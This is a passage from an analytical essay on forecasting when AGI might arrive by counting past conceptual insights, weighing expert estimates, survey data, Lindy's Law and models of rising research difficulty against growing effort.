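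A curve too gentle to detect can still change the forecast a lot. Suppose half the insights had arrived by 2018. If insights arrive at a constant rate from 1945 onward, the rest will take another 73 years. If the rate instead doubled between 1945 and 2018 and keeps rising by the same amount each year, the rest will take 47 years.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users about the linear-growth assumption in the question "Will the growth rate of conceptual AI insights remain linear in 2019?" One year of data could hardly have answered it. Suppose the normal rate is one insight a year. The chance of seeing one or two in a given year is then 55%, and if the rate has doubled it is 54%, so that result would be almost no help in telling the two rates apart. Three or more would suggest a faster rate, but the chance of that is only 32% even after a doubling. New insights are also hard to recognise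 so soon. BenchCouncil has just one entry that begins in 2019, a GAN called StyleGAN that generates realistic faces, and it's debatable whether that is an insight or a refinement.

### Huebner's count of inventions per person

People were arguing about lists of discoveries long before the Median Group made one. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, measured the pace of innovation in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). Huebner took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. A smooth curve fitted to the results peaks in 1873 and then falls steeply. Extending the curve, Huebner estimated that by 2004 humanity had reached 85% of the technology that would ever be economically feasible, and would reach 95%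 in 2038.

Huebner accepted that the choice of events was subjective but argued that a subjective list is still useful if its makers apply the same criteria to every period. The critics mostly attacked this point. According to *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), Ray Kurzweil, who believes that technological progress is exponential, dismissed the events as an arbitrary list that doesn't measure innovation. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, accepted the findings but thought the list-makers had missed much of what was new. For example, he said, a modern car depends on a huge amount of computing for its design, manufacture and supply chain, but hardly anyone sees that as a series of inventions. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, "it is probably a minor event".

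That reply isn't convincing for AI, where specialists took decades to appreciate ReLU. Smart's worry may apply more strongly now, since AI companies keep many methods secret, and a historian can't list an insight nobody has published.

Huebner also used US patents per person, which avoids having to judge each invention's importance, and found a peak around 1915. Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005) reports that the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999, when Huebner's data ended. Smart added a few years of newer data and found that the rate was back to 95% of the peak, which made the decline look temporary.

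People also disagree about whether to split one technology into several entries. Space shuttle flights from 1981 to 2003 account for 37 of the entries in Bunch and Hellemans's book, and Huebner notes that some people would count only the first as new technology. He argued that removing such minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper, because they are more common in recent years. Removing recent refinements from a list of AI insights would likewise flatten the end of the line.

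Huebner found a steep decline in innovation per person, but his results conflict less with the linear-growth assumption than this suggests. An insight-based model counts discoveries per year, not per person, and there were more innovations in the 20th century than in the 19th. Multiplying Huebner's fitted rate by the world's population gives about 33 events a year in 1950, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000. The yearly count has therefore been fairly steady since the Second World War, and the running total is close to a straight line.

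Adler reports that Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation instead of listing discoveries. This avoids arguments about what counts as a discovery. For AI, however, it would combine the effects of new ideas with those of faster computers, which the Median Group was trying to avoid.

### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's S-curve

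Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had also used lists. Its charts show the major milestones in the history of the universe, from the big bang to the internet, arriving at ever shorter intervals. Kurzweil took this as evidence of exponential progress leading to a "singularity", a period of extremely fast technological change. The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who reached very different conclusions.

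Modis complained that Kurzweil had presented the data as evidence from 15 independent sources. Modis had collected 14 sets of milestones, and two weren't independent. One had arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them, and the other was Modis's own guesses. The remaining 12 sets heavily influenced both. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was an average of 13 of the others. Agreement among lists like these is weak evidence that they are complete or correct, and the overlap formula would make them look far more complete than they are.

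The method also depends on treating all the milestones as equally important. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains that the original study combined the sources into 28 milestones and calculated how much complexity each one added to the world:

added complexity = importance ÷ years until the next milestone.

If every milestone is given the same importance, the result depends entirely on the gaps between milestones. Adding one more milestone splits a gap in two and creates a burst of complexity.

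Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the results. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The two fit about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point. On the exponential, the next five milestones should have arrived in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, whereas the S-curve puts the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis counts no new milestones since the 1990s and concludes that the exponential was wrong.

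The missing milestones do count against the exponential, but Modis both made the forecasts and decides what counts as a milestone. Someone updating the list in 2026 might well add large language models, perhaps under 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That would be 13 years after the date the exponential predicted and 11 years before the S-curve's date. In 2006 Modis was more cautious about both curves, writing that "there are too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

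According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil agrees with Modis that growth will eventually level off, and says they disagree only about how long that will take. Their disagreement matters for insight counts because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. While a logistic total rises from a quarter to three quarters of its final value, its growth rate stays within 25% of its peak. A count of insights that has followed a straight line since 1945 could therefore be in the middle of an S-curve, with a slowdown still to come. Modis told Adler that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with "as much change as there is behind us" still ahead.

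## How can anyone estimate how many discoveries remain?

Modis could estimate how much change lay ahead because an S-curve levels off, and its bend shows roughly where. The Median Group's count of AI insights has no clear bend, and a straight line shows almost nothing about how many discoveries remain, however carefully someone compiles the list.

### Why a straight line hides the total

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a region. Suppose collectors search two forests for beetles over four equal periods and record each species they haven't seen before.

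| Period | New species, Forest A | New species, Forest B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 19 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Total so far | 75 | 75 |

In Forest A the new species are running out. If the collectors find a fixed share of the remaining species in each period, then

new species = share × (total − species already found).

The collectors found 40 new species when they knew none, 20 when they knew 40, 10 when they knew 60 and five when they knew 70. Each known species lowers the next period's finds by half a species, so the finds reach zero at 80 known species. They have found 75, so five remain. Small errors in the records hardly matter. If the collectors had dated one find to the third period instead of the second, the fitted line would still give a total of 80.

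For Forest B, the same calculation gives a total of about 3,400. But moving one find from the second period to the third makes the fitted line slope upwards, so it never reaches zero and gives no total. Much smaller totals fit too. A forest with 300 in total would yield about 21, 19, 18 and 17 new species, and chance could easily explain the difference from the real figures.

Even a total of 80 species could produce Forest B's record if the collectors worked harder in each period than in the one before. They would have to find 24% of the remaining species in the first period, then 31%, 43% and 79%. The count would rise in a straight line until the species had almost run out. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, so AI insights could also accumulate at a steady rate even if few remain.

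The comparison with beetles is also imperfect because a flattening curve would show how many insights AI researchers were likely to find, but AGI might need only some of them, or might need an idea from outside the field. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the number remaining in some other way. The Median Group's Pareto prior provides an estimate, but only by assuming that the forecaster's uncertainty follows a particular distribution.

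### Experts who expect one or two more breakthroughs

Some researchers simply give a number. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). He suggested that these might involve continual learning (continuing to learn after release), better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can take in at one time), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He thought that scaling up existing methods might be enough, but leaned towards the view that something new would be needed, and expected AGI in five to ten years.

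That works out at about five years per breakthrough. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, traces how Hassabis's forecast has since shortened, from a very good chance of AGI within five years in April to three to five years in June and two to three in October. At January's pace, two to three years isn't long enough for even one breakthrough. Hassabis may now think that fewer breakthroughs are missing, or that they will come faster. Or his earlier forecasts may have included time for something other than ideas, such as adding computing power, which he called the biggest bottleneck in April.

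Hassabis doesn't seem to have made the target easier. In January, he required AGI to match the best human scientists and artists, including the ability to produce something like general relativity. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October he proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. Others use easier targets. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz that AGI was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree AI had already passed it. The number of discoveries remaining is zero with Altman's target and one or two with Hassabis's, even if the two men agree about what today's systems can do.

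Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), thinks that large language models (LLMs) are the wrong starting point, but Hassabis expects them to be a key component of AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. These views imply different counts of the discoveries already made as well as of those remaining. If LeCun is right, some of the recent insights on a list like the Median Group's are improvements to systems that won't become AGI.

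Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a gap in current AI but didn't estimate how many ideas would close it. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that AI was returning to research, this time with big computers. He thought the fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. With the number of missing ideas left open, his forecast for AI that learns as people do was correspondingly wide, at five to 20 years.

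Early optimism about AI has a poor record. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, predicted that ten scientists would make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. But in an early survey described by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, the median estimate was 50 years, longer than the typical answer in more recent surveys.

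These forecasters predicted dates, not the number of missing breakthroughs, so their forecasts don't directly test a claim like Hassabis's, but recent history allows a rough test. Since 2020, AI companies have made two large changes to how they train language models, one behind ChatGPT in 2022 and one behind reasoning models in 2024. Anyone who said in 2020 that AGI was two breakthroughs away would have to explain why, by Hassabis's standard, it still needed one or two in 2026. In an earlier interview, Hassabis had named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing, and versions of all three were still on his list in January 2026.

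### Asking researchers how far their field has come

The economist Robin Hanson asked experts about past progress instead of the future. Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson informally asked about 15 AI researchers, in areas such as language processing, analogical reasoning and robotic grasping, how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Around half of the answers were between 5% and 10%, and almost all the answers for subfields that hadn't already passed human level were below 10%.

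If the pace stays the same, the Median Group's formula for a guessed fraction gives the remaining wait, using 20 years instead of the years since 1945. An answer of 10% implies 180 more years, and 5% implies 380. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median date of 2392 from the responses, or 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% given in 2012 implies the same date. Hanson also guessed 5–10% for the areas of AI he knew best, and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

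Respondents to a larger survey gave very different answers. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question, but about progress since they had entered their subfield, whether two years earlier or 30. The 107 usable answers give a median of only 36 years from 2020, and experience accounts for much of the difference.

| Time in the subfield | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
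|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

This pattern can arise even if older researchers are no more pessimistic. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance to human level between 1996 and 2011, then another 15% by 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen 20% covered in 20 years, which implies 80 more years. Someone who joined in 2011 has seen 15 of the remaining 95 points covered in five years, which implies about 27 more. Both describe the same history accurately, and their forecasts differ only because the method projects forward the average pace each has seen. The example assumes that progress is accelerating, as 67% of the 2016 respondents said it was.

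Hanson's respondents were less likely to report acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one who did, while the later summary lists four, along with three who thought the pace was steady and two who thought it was slowing. With so few people, the choice of subfields matters a lot. Hanson included knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which had no respondents in the machine learning survey. If AGI needs these subfields, the 2016 figure leaves out some of the slowest work.

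The answers also depend on how people divide up the field. In the 2016 survey, people who named machine learning as a whole gave answers implying 32 years to human-level ability, while those who named a narrow specialty implied 44. If machine learning as a whole can't reach human level until its parts do, the first number should be at least as large as the second. Also, the fraction of the distance covered toward human ability isn't the same as the fraction of the necessary insights found. A field can make its last necessary discoveries early and then spend decades improving its data and equipment, or it can seem to make little progress until one idea leads to rapid gains.

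Hanson also has a more general argument that doesn't depend on the survey. As AI Impacts summarises it, nobody has a good sense of how much research remains, and if progress isn't especially lumpy, people should think it unlikely that they are within, say, five years of the end. The Pareto prior with a shape of 1 quantifies this idea, giving someone in 2018 only a 6% chance of AGI in the next five years. Better evidence about what is missing could overturn this conclusion.

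### Missing abilities are not missing insights

One way to get such evidence is to list what people can do and check which of those things AI can't. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading theory of human intelligence, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth ten points, so an AGI scores 100.

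| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores count against Hanson's forecast. Language processing was one of the subfields in Hanson's survey, and about a decade later GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing. Most of the field's progress came after the period Hanson's respondents described.

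Extrapolating the total score is unreliable because it hides the lack of progress in long-term memory storage. The total rose by 30 points in two years, and at that rate the remaining 43 would take just under three more. But the score for memory storage stayed at zero, so extrapolating it the same way would never bring it to ten. GPT-5 couldn't recall yesterday's conversation unless someone supplied it again. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with 90 points would be badly impaired if the missing ten were for memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason. A system that did 90% as well as people on speed would earn nine points, although speed can't make up for being unable to retain anything new.

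Counting the gaps doesn't give the number of missing insights either. Seven of GPT-5's missing points are for speed, and faster hardware might supply some of them without a new insight. The gains in sight and hearing after GPT-4 didn't obviously need a fundamental discovery, because researchers already had methods for feeding images and sound into a Transformer. One insight can also fill several gaps. Training models to reason at length before answering probably helped GPT-5 with both mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, which account for 13 of the 30 points it gained.

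Memory is the hardest case to classify. Developers often make up for its absence by putting more text into the context window or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of general ability. They suggest that real memory might be a small add-on that continually adjusts the model's connections as it gains experience. Their example is a LoRA adapter, a technique introduced in 2021 that trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original network unchanged. If something like that works, raising the lowest score in the table would take engineering and perhaps no new insight. But Hassabis, discussing much the same gap, said in January that nobody had solved the problem of a model that changes over time.

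### How new would a new paradigm have to be?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI and asks how much that would delay it. The essay treats AI designs as an evolutionary tree, with these landmarks on the branch that led to modern LLMs:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with at least one layer of units between its input and output
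- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the Transformer and LLMs
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgments of a model's answers) and chatbots
- 2024: chain of thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps and can spend more computation on each answer

Alexander asks which of these ancestors a new paradigm for AGI, if one is needed, would share with LLMs. His essay argues that it would very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is a neural network, and would probably use deep learning. LeCun would go back only to the point before LLMs. Researchers should expect to wait longer for a deeper change.

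Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last comparable discovery, the chance that the next arrives within t years is

t ÷ (T + t).

This gives a 50% chance after another T years and a 25% chance after another T/3 years. The first two rows of the table give Astral Codex Ten's figures, and the third applies the same formula to an older landmark.

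| AGI needs something as new as | Last example | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander points out that the three to five years in the first two rows roughly matches the timeline of people who expect LLMs to become AGI. So someone who is sure that LLMs are a dead end may still have to give AGI around 2030 a substantial chance. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to building up the necessary computing power, which companies now have.

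The formula is the Median Group's Pareto prior with a shape of 1, and differs only in its starting year. Starting in 1945 gives a median wait of 81 years from 2026, and starting in 2017 gives nine. Alexander can start in 2017 because the essay assumes that AGI needs only one more paradigm. If AGI needs two, the rule can't usefully estimate the wait for the second, because T is zero on the day the first arrives and the formula predicts another immediately.

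Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out the difficulty. One asked whether a forecaster writing five minutes after the release of GPT-1 should have expected the next paradigm in five minutes. Another objected that the argument rests on a single data point. A third applied the rule to the roughly 300,000 years that humans have lived without AGI and got the year 302026 for its arrival.

A more detailed objection used Alexander's own landmarks. In 2007, 40 years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have predicted another 40 years until the next breakthrough, but deep learning arrived in three. In 2011 it would have predicted one more year, but LLMs took six. Someone defending the essay replied that the aim was to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, giving more weight to recent ones in case the pace had changed.

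The two failures count against the rule less than they seem to, but successes wouldn't support it much either. At a random moment in any completed gap between discoveries, the rule is equally likely to predict too short a wait or too long a wait, whatever the history of the field. It predicts too short a wait in the first half of the gap and too long a wait in the second half. The rule works less well if people choose when to use it, because they tend to ask about the next breakthrough soon after the last one, when the rule gives its shortest waits.

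Some commenters used the gaps between landmarks instead. One argued that a change as large as deep learning should take 40 to 50 years, because deep learning came that long after the multi-layer perceptron. But another noticed that Alexander had left out backpropagation. Adding it under 1986 splits that 43-year gap into 19 and 24 years. The gaps since 2010 are seven, five and two years, or just under five on average. At that pace, one or two more landmarks would take five to nine years, close to what Hassabis predicted in January. But the later landmarks also seem smaller, since few people would rank human feedback with deep learning. The gaps may have shrunk partly because the list includes lesser discoveries as it nears the present.

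Several readers also questioned the claim about the brain, noting that biological neurons work continuously, communicate in both directions and learn as they go, whereas an LLM's connections stay fixed while it answers. A commenter who thought the brain's analog hardware was essential suggested a wait of about 80 years, because the missing change would be even larger than digital computing. Alexander's reasoning still works if this is true, but it gives a much later date, and the rule provides no way to determine which depth is right.

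### Could anyone know that they were two insights away?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks people understand minds far too poorly to say that only one or two discoveries remain. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, he argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search over a very long time, with constant feedback on what worked. People have found few such ideas, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't think much of the ones they have. On his view, nobody can know that they are two insights away without knowing what all the others were.

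Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, but wants a reason to expect the trend to extend to truly creative work. A system trained on human writing could learn to do almost everything people have already written about and still lack whatever allowed them to think of those things in the first place. Children, for example, mostly form the concept of a chair on their own and attach the word to it later.

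Demski gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. His main evidence was that AI companies had already changed course twice in four years when a method approached its limits, and he asked what the next four years might bring. A model that only predicts human text can't easily do better than the people who wrote it. The first change, training on human feedback, raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can produce. The second, training on problems with checkable answers, raised it again because a model could keep whatever reasoning led to a correct answer, even if no person had thought of it.

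That argument concerns the discovery rate and leaves open how many more changes of this kind are necessary, an issue another participant, Mateusz, raised. Whenever someone names a weakness in LLMs, Demski can suggest a way round it, but the exchange could go on forever because there may be weaknesses nobody has noticed yet. A list of known obstacles therefore gives only a minimum for the number of changes needed. If fixing each obstacle reveals another, critics' lists could stay at three obstacles throughout a search that takes 50 insights.

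Demski gave two answers. The first is that people who build AI can fail and try again as often as they like, so they don't need to foresee every obstacle. This explains why they would eventually succeed, but it doesn't limit how long they take. The second is that they may not need to overcome every obstacle themselves, if AI becomes good enough at research to do the rest. They would then need only the discoveries that lead to an AI that can do AI research, which could be far fewer than those needed for an AI that can do everything.

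Demski conceded that the LLMs of the time made basic logical errors when asked to prove new theorems, but AI systems have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics. Those results weaken the case that AI systems can't do original work, though they don't settle the question for someone who, like Hassabis, distinguishes solving a hard problem from inventing a new theory.

There is also evidence that some gaps are easier to close than they look. LLMs need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers try to train models on a human-sized amount of text. Demski notes that, with some design changes and repeated passes through the data, these models have matched GPT-2, an LLM from 2019. Adjusting existing methods may therefore close part of a gap that seemed to require a new theory of learning.

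Neither side had a way to measure how many discoveries remained, and Demski admitted that his median estimate of the time until superintelligence depended on whom he had talked to. He put it at decades when he had talked with Benson-Tilsen, but at less than ten years when he had talked with people who expect it soon.

### If only one discovery is missing

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, believes that AGI depends on a learning method nobody has found yet. An LLM learns mostly by imitation, predicting what a person would write next, and its connections stay fixed once it is in use. It can keep notes in its context window, whereas spending a year on an unfamiliar subject changes a person's brain. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten explain the argument that a system can't learn to do this by imitating people who have done it, and that further training on checkable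 problems can't turn an imitator into a continual learner. On this view, the system has to learn continually from the start.

Others in the same discussion thought that companies already knew roughly how to let models learn on the job but had little reason to do it. Models already update their connections during training, and developers then freeze them. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, and a customer whose copy learned on the job would have to start again with each new model. Byrnes, Hassabis, and Hendrycks and colleagues all agree that today's AI lacks this kind of learning, but closing the gap could take a new paradigm, one breakthrough among several, or better use of a known method.

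If Byrnes is right that AGI needs only one more insight, and researchers discover one insight a year, the basic formula gives a wait of one year. But the formula assumes that every new insight is one that AGI needs. Suppose instead that researchers have 50 insights still to find and discover one a year in random order. If AGI needs one particular insight among the 50, the average wait is 25.5 years. If it needs two, the average is 34 years, and if it needs five, the average is 42.5 years. Going from five missing insights to one shortens the wait by only 40%, because researchers spend most of the time discovering insights that AGI doesn't need.

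Real researchers don't search at random. Google DeepMind is deliberately working on continual learning, which should bring the date forward. The answer might already exist. Alexander expects that if scaling stops working, AI companies will try out existing proposals, and one of those could be the missing method, overlooked as ReLU once was.

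## Do the easy discoveries come first, and how much would that delay arrival?

Researchers who can choose their problems usually start with the ones they think they can solve, so the problems left over tend to be harder. According to the low-hanging-fruit objection, each new insight therefore takes more research effort (labour and equipment) than the one before, so the discovery rate will fall and a straight line drawn through past discoveries predicts arrival too early.

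Even if the easy discoveries come first, that may not delay arrival, because growing effort can make up for rising difficulty, as it did for the beetle collectors who worked harder in each period. Testing the objection therefore requires measuring both how fast difficulty rises and how fast effort grows.

### Smaller asteroids and heavier elements

Nobody has a scale for the difficulty of an insight. In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) used size as a stand-in for difficulty in three fields where each discovery is a physical thing. Big asteroids and big mammals are easier to spot than small ones, while heavy chemical elements are harder to find than light ones because they are rare and unstable. Arbesman averaged the size of each year's discoveries and fitted a curve that falls by a fixed percentage a year.

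| Discovery | Measure of ease | Yearly decline | Years to halve | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 1802–2008 | Average diameter | 2.5% | 28 | 0.93 |
| Mammal species, 1760–2003 | Average weight | 2.6% | 27 | 0.31 |
| Elements, 1669–2006 | Average of 1 ÷ atomic weight | 0.7% | 93 | 0.35 |

The ease of discovery fell for mammals, chemical elements and asteroids, though the curve fits the first two loosely. Yet biologists still described about 250 new mammals a decade and chemists found about four elements a decade, so both totals rose roughly linearly, while the total for asteroids grew almost exponentially. Arbesman explains this by treating each year's discoveries as the product of effort and ease, with growing effort making up for falling ease.

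Size is a poor guide to how much effort a discovery took. An asteroid half as wide reflects only a quarter as much light, but a telescope four times as sensitive may cost less than the old one did. Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Eurekometrics*, call size a "crude proxy" for difficulty and say that new methods in computing are much harder to measure this way. AI insights are mostly new methods in computing, so we can't apply the table's decline rates to them.

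### The cost of keeping Moore's law going

Economists have measured effort more directly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research and development spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so spending on equipment is included as the number of people it could have hired.

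Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth, about 35% a year, held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The estimated fall depends on whose research is counted, ranging from a factor of 8 on the narrowest industry-wide measure to a factor of 26 on the broadest.

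| Field | Growth in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (seed research) | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer survival, 1975–2006 (clinical trials) | 16-fold | 23-fold |

Cotton research is an exception, having become slightly more productive if work on pests and weeds is included. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterward, which led Bloom and colleagues to suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. AI could be such a field, since much of its early work had to wait for adequate computers.

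Estimates of research productivity depend heavily on the unit used to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research, argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips became about three million times as dense between 1971 and 2014, so doubling the density in 2014 meant adding far more transistors than doubling it in 1971. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 150,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

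Each insight on the Median Group's list is a single discovery, not a fixed number of transistors or a fixed percentage. New drugs are the closest match in the table, because there the researchers simply counted approvals. The number of approvals per year shows little trend, while effort rose ninefold. But counting drugs has the same weakness as counting insights, because a minor one adds as much to the total as a major one.

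### Why growing effort can keep the line straight

A short equation shows how rising difficulty can produce a straight line. Let N be the count, S the research effort in a given year, and c a number that converts effort into discoveries. Suppose each insight makes the next one harder by a fixed proportion k. The discovery rate is then

dN/dt = c × S × e^(−kN).

With k = 0.05, each insight raises the effort needed for the next by about 5%, and 14 insights double it.

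Now let effort grow at a rate g. This pushes the discovery rate up by g a year. Rising difficulty pushes it down by k for every insight found, or by k times the discovery rate each year. Putting the two together,

growth of the discovery rate = g − k × discovery rate.

Growing effort and rising difficulty balance when the discovery rate equals g ÷ k. If effort grows by 5% a year and each insight makes the remaining problems 5% harder (k = 0.05), that rate is one insight a year. If researchers were finding two a year, problems would get 10% harder annually while effort grew by only 5%, so discovery would slow towards one a year and settle there. If they were finding one every two years, effort would grow faster than difficulty, and discovery would speed up towards the same rate.

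The full solution, starting from a count of zero and an effort of S₀, is

N = (1 ÷ k) × ln[1 + (c × k × S₀ ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)].

After enough time the exponential term dwarfs the rest, the logarithm undoes it, and N grows along a line with slope g ÷ k.

So the objection's premise that easy discoveries come first, combined with steadily growing effort, predicts the straight line that the Median Group found. That line is therefore no defence against the objection, and may even support its premise. If insights arrived at a constant rate from 1945 to 2018 while effort grew by 5% a year, the effort spent per insight rose about 38-fold.

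### What happens if effort stops growing

Suppose that insights are arriving at one a year, k is 0.05, and effort then stays fixed at its present level. Each discovery still makes the next one harder, and nothing offsets this any more. The time needed to find n more insights is

(e^(kn) − 1) ÷ (k × present discovery rate).

The next 20 insights take about 34 years instead of 20, and the next 40 take about 128 years instead of 40. Discovery never stops, but the number of insights grows only logarithmically with time.

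A forecaster can use this result without knowing k. On the steady line the discovery rate is g ÷ k, so if the line predicts a wait of W years, the wait with frozen effort is

(e^(gW) − 1) ÷ g.

The answer depends only on the straight-line forecast and how fast effort had been growing before the freeze. Splitting every insight in two would double the discovery rate and halve k, but it wouldn't change the answer.

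| Wait on the straight line | Effort had grown 2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 years | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| 20 years | 25 | 34 | 64 |
| 40 years | 61 | 128 | 536 |

The objection hardly matters to someone who expects AGI soon. In the 5% column, the ten years at the upper end of Hassabis's January 2026 forecast would become 13. The delay is much longer for someone who thinks the work is half done. If effort had grown by 5% a year until 2018 and then stayed constant, the Median Group's date for that person would have moved from 2091 to about 2768.

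The same freeze lowers the model's probabilities less sharply. With a Pareto shape of 1, the chance of AGI falls from 31% to 21% by 2050 and from 53% to 31% by 2100. With a shape of 0.23, which comes close to the published forecast, it falls from 8% to 5% by 2050 and from 16% to 8% by 2100. Most of the probability of an early arrival comes from cases where few insights remain, and those cases need little extra effort.

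### How fast has AI research grown?

Research effort was still growing in 2018. According to AI Impacts, six of the seven largest AI conferences had a combined 27,396 attendees that year, nearly four times as many as in 2011, after average growth of 21% a year. Attendance is a rough measure of effort, since it includes students and recruiters and counts people twice if they go to two conferences. It also leaves out equipment, which was growing much faster. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every three and a half months between 2012 and 2018.

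Counting authors gives higher growth rates for narrower fields. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured effort by the number of people publishing on a subject. Their results imply that the number of authors writing about deep learning for computer vision grew by almost 90% a year between 2012 and 2022, and the number writing about reinforcement learning by almost 60% a year between 2015 and 2019. Much of this growth comes from the low starting point. As they point out, a narrow measure of effort in a new field can grow far faster than a broad one, and it is often unclear which to use.

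If effort in AI sped up after 2011, then under the equation discovery should have sped up too. Growth of 21% a year, or 19% with continuous compounding, raises the long-run pace in the worked example from one insight a year to almost four. The pace would rise gradually, so the field would have found about 11 insights from 2011 to 2018 instead of seven. Random arrivals at the old rate would produce 11 or more in that period about one time in ten, so even a perfect list might not have revealed the acceleration by 2018.

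Freezing effort after such fast growth would also delay arrival much more. If the count of discoveries had stayed on a straight line only because effort grew by 21% a year, a freeze would turn a wait of ten years on the straight-line forecast into 30, and a wait of 20 years into about 230.

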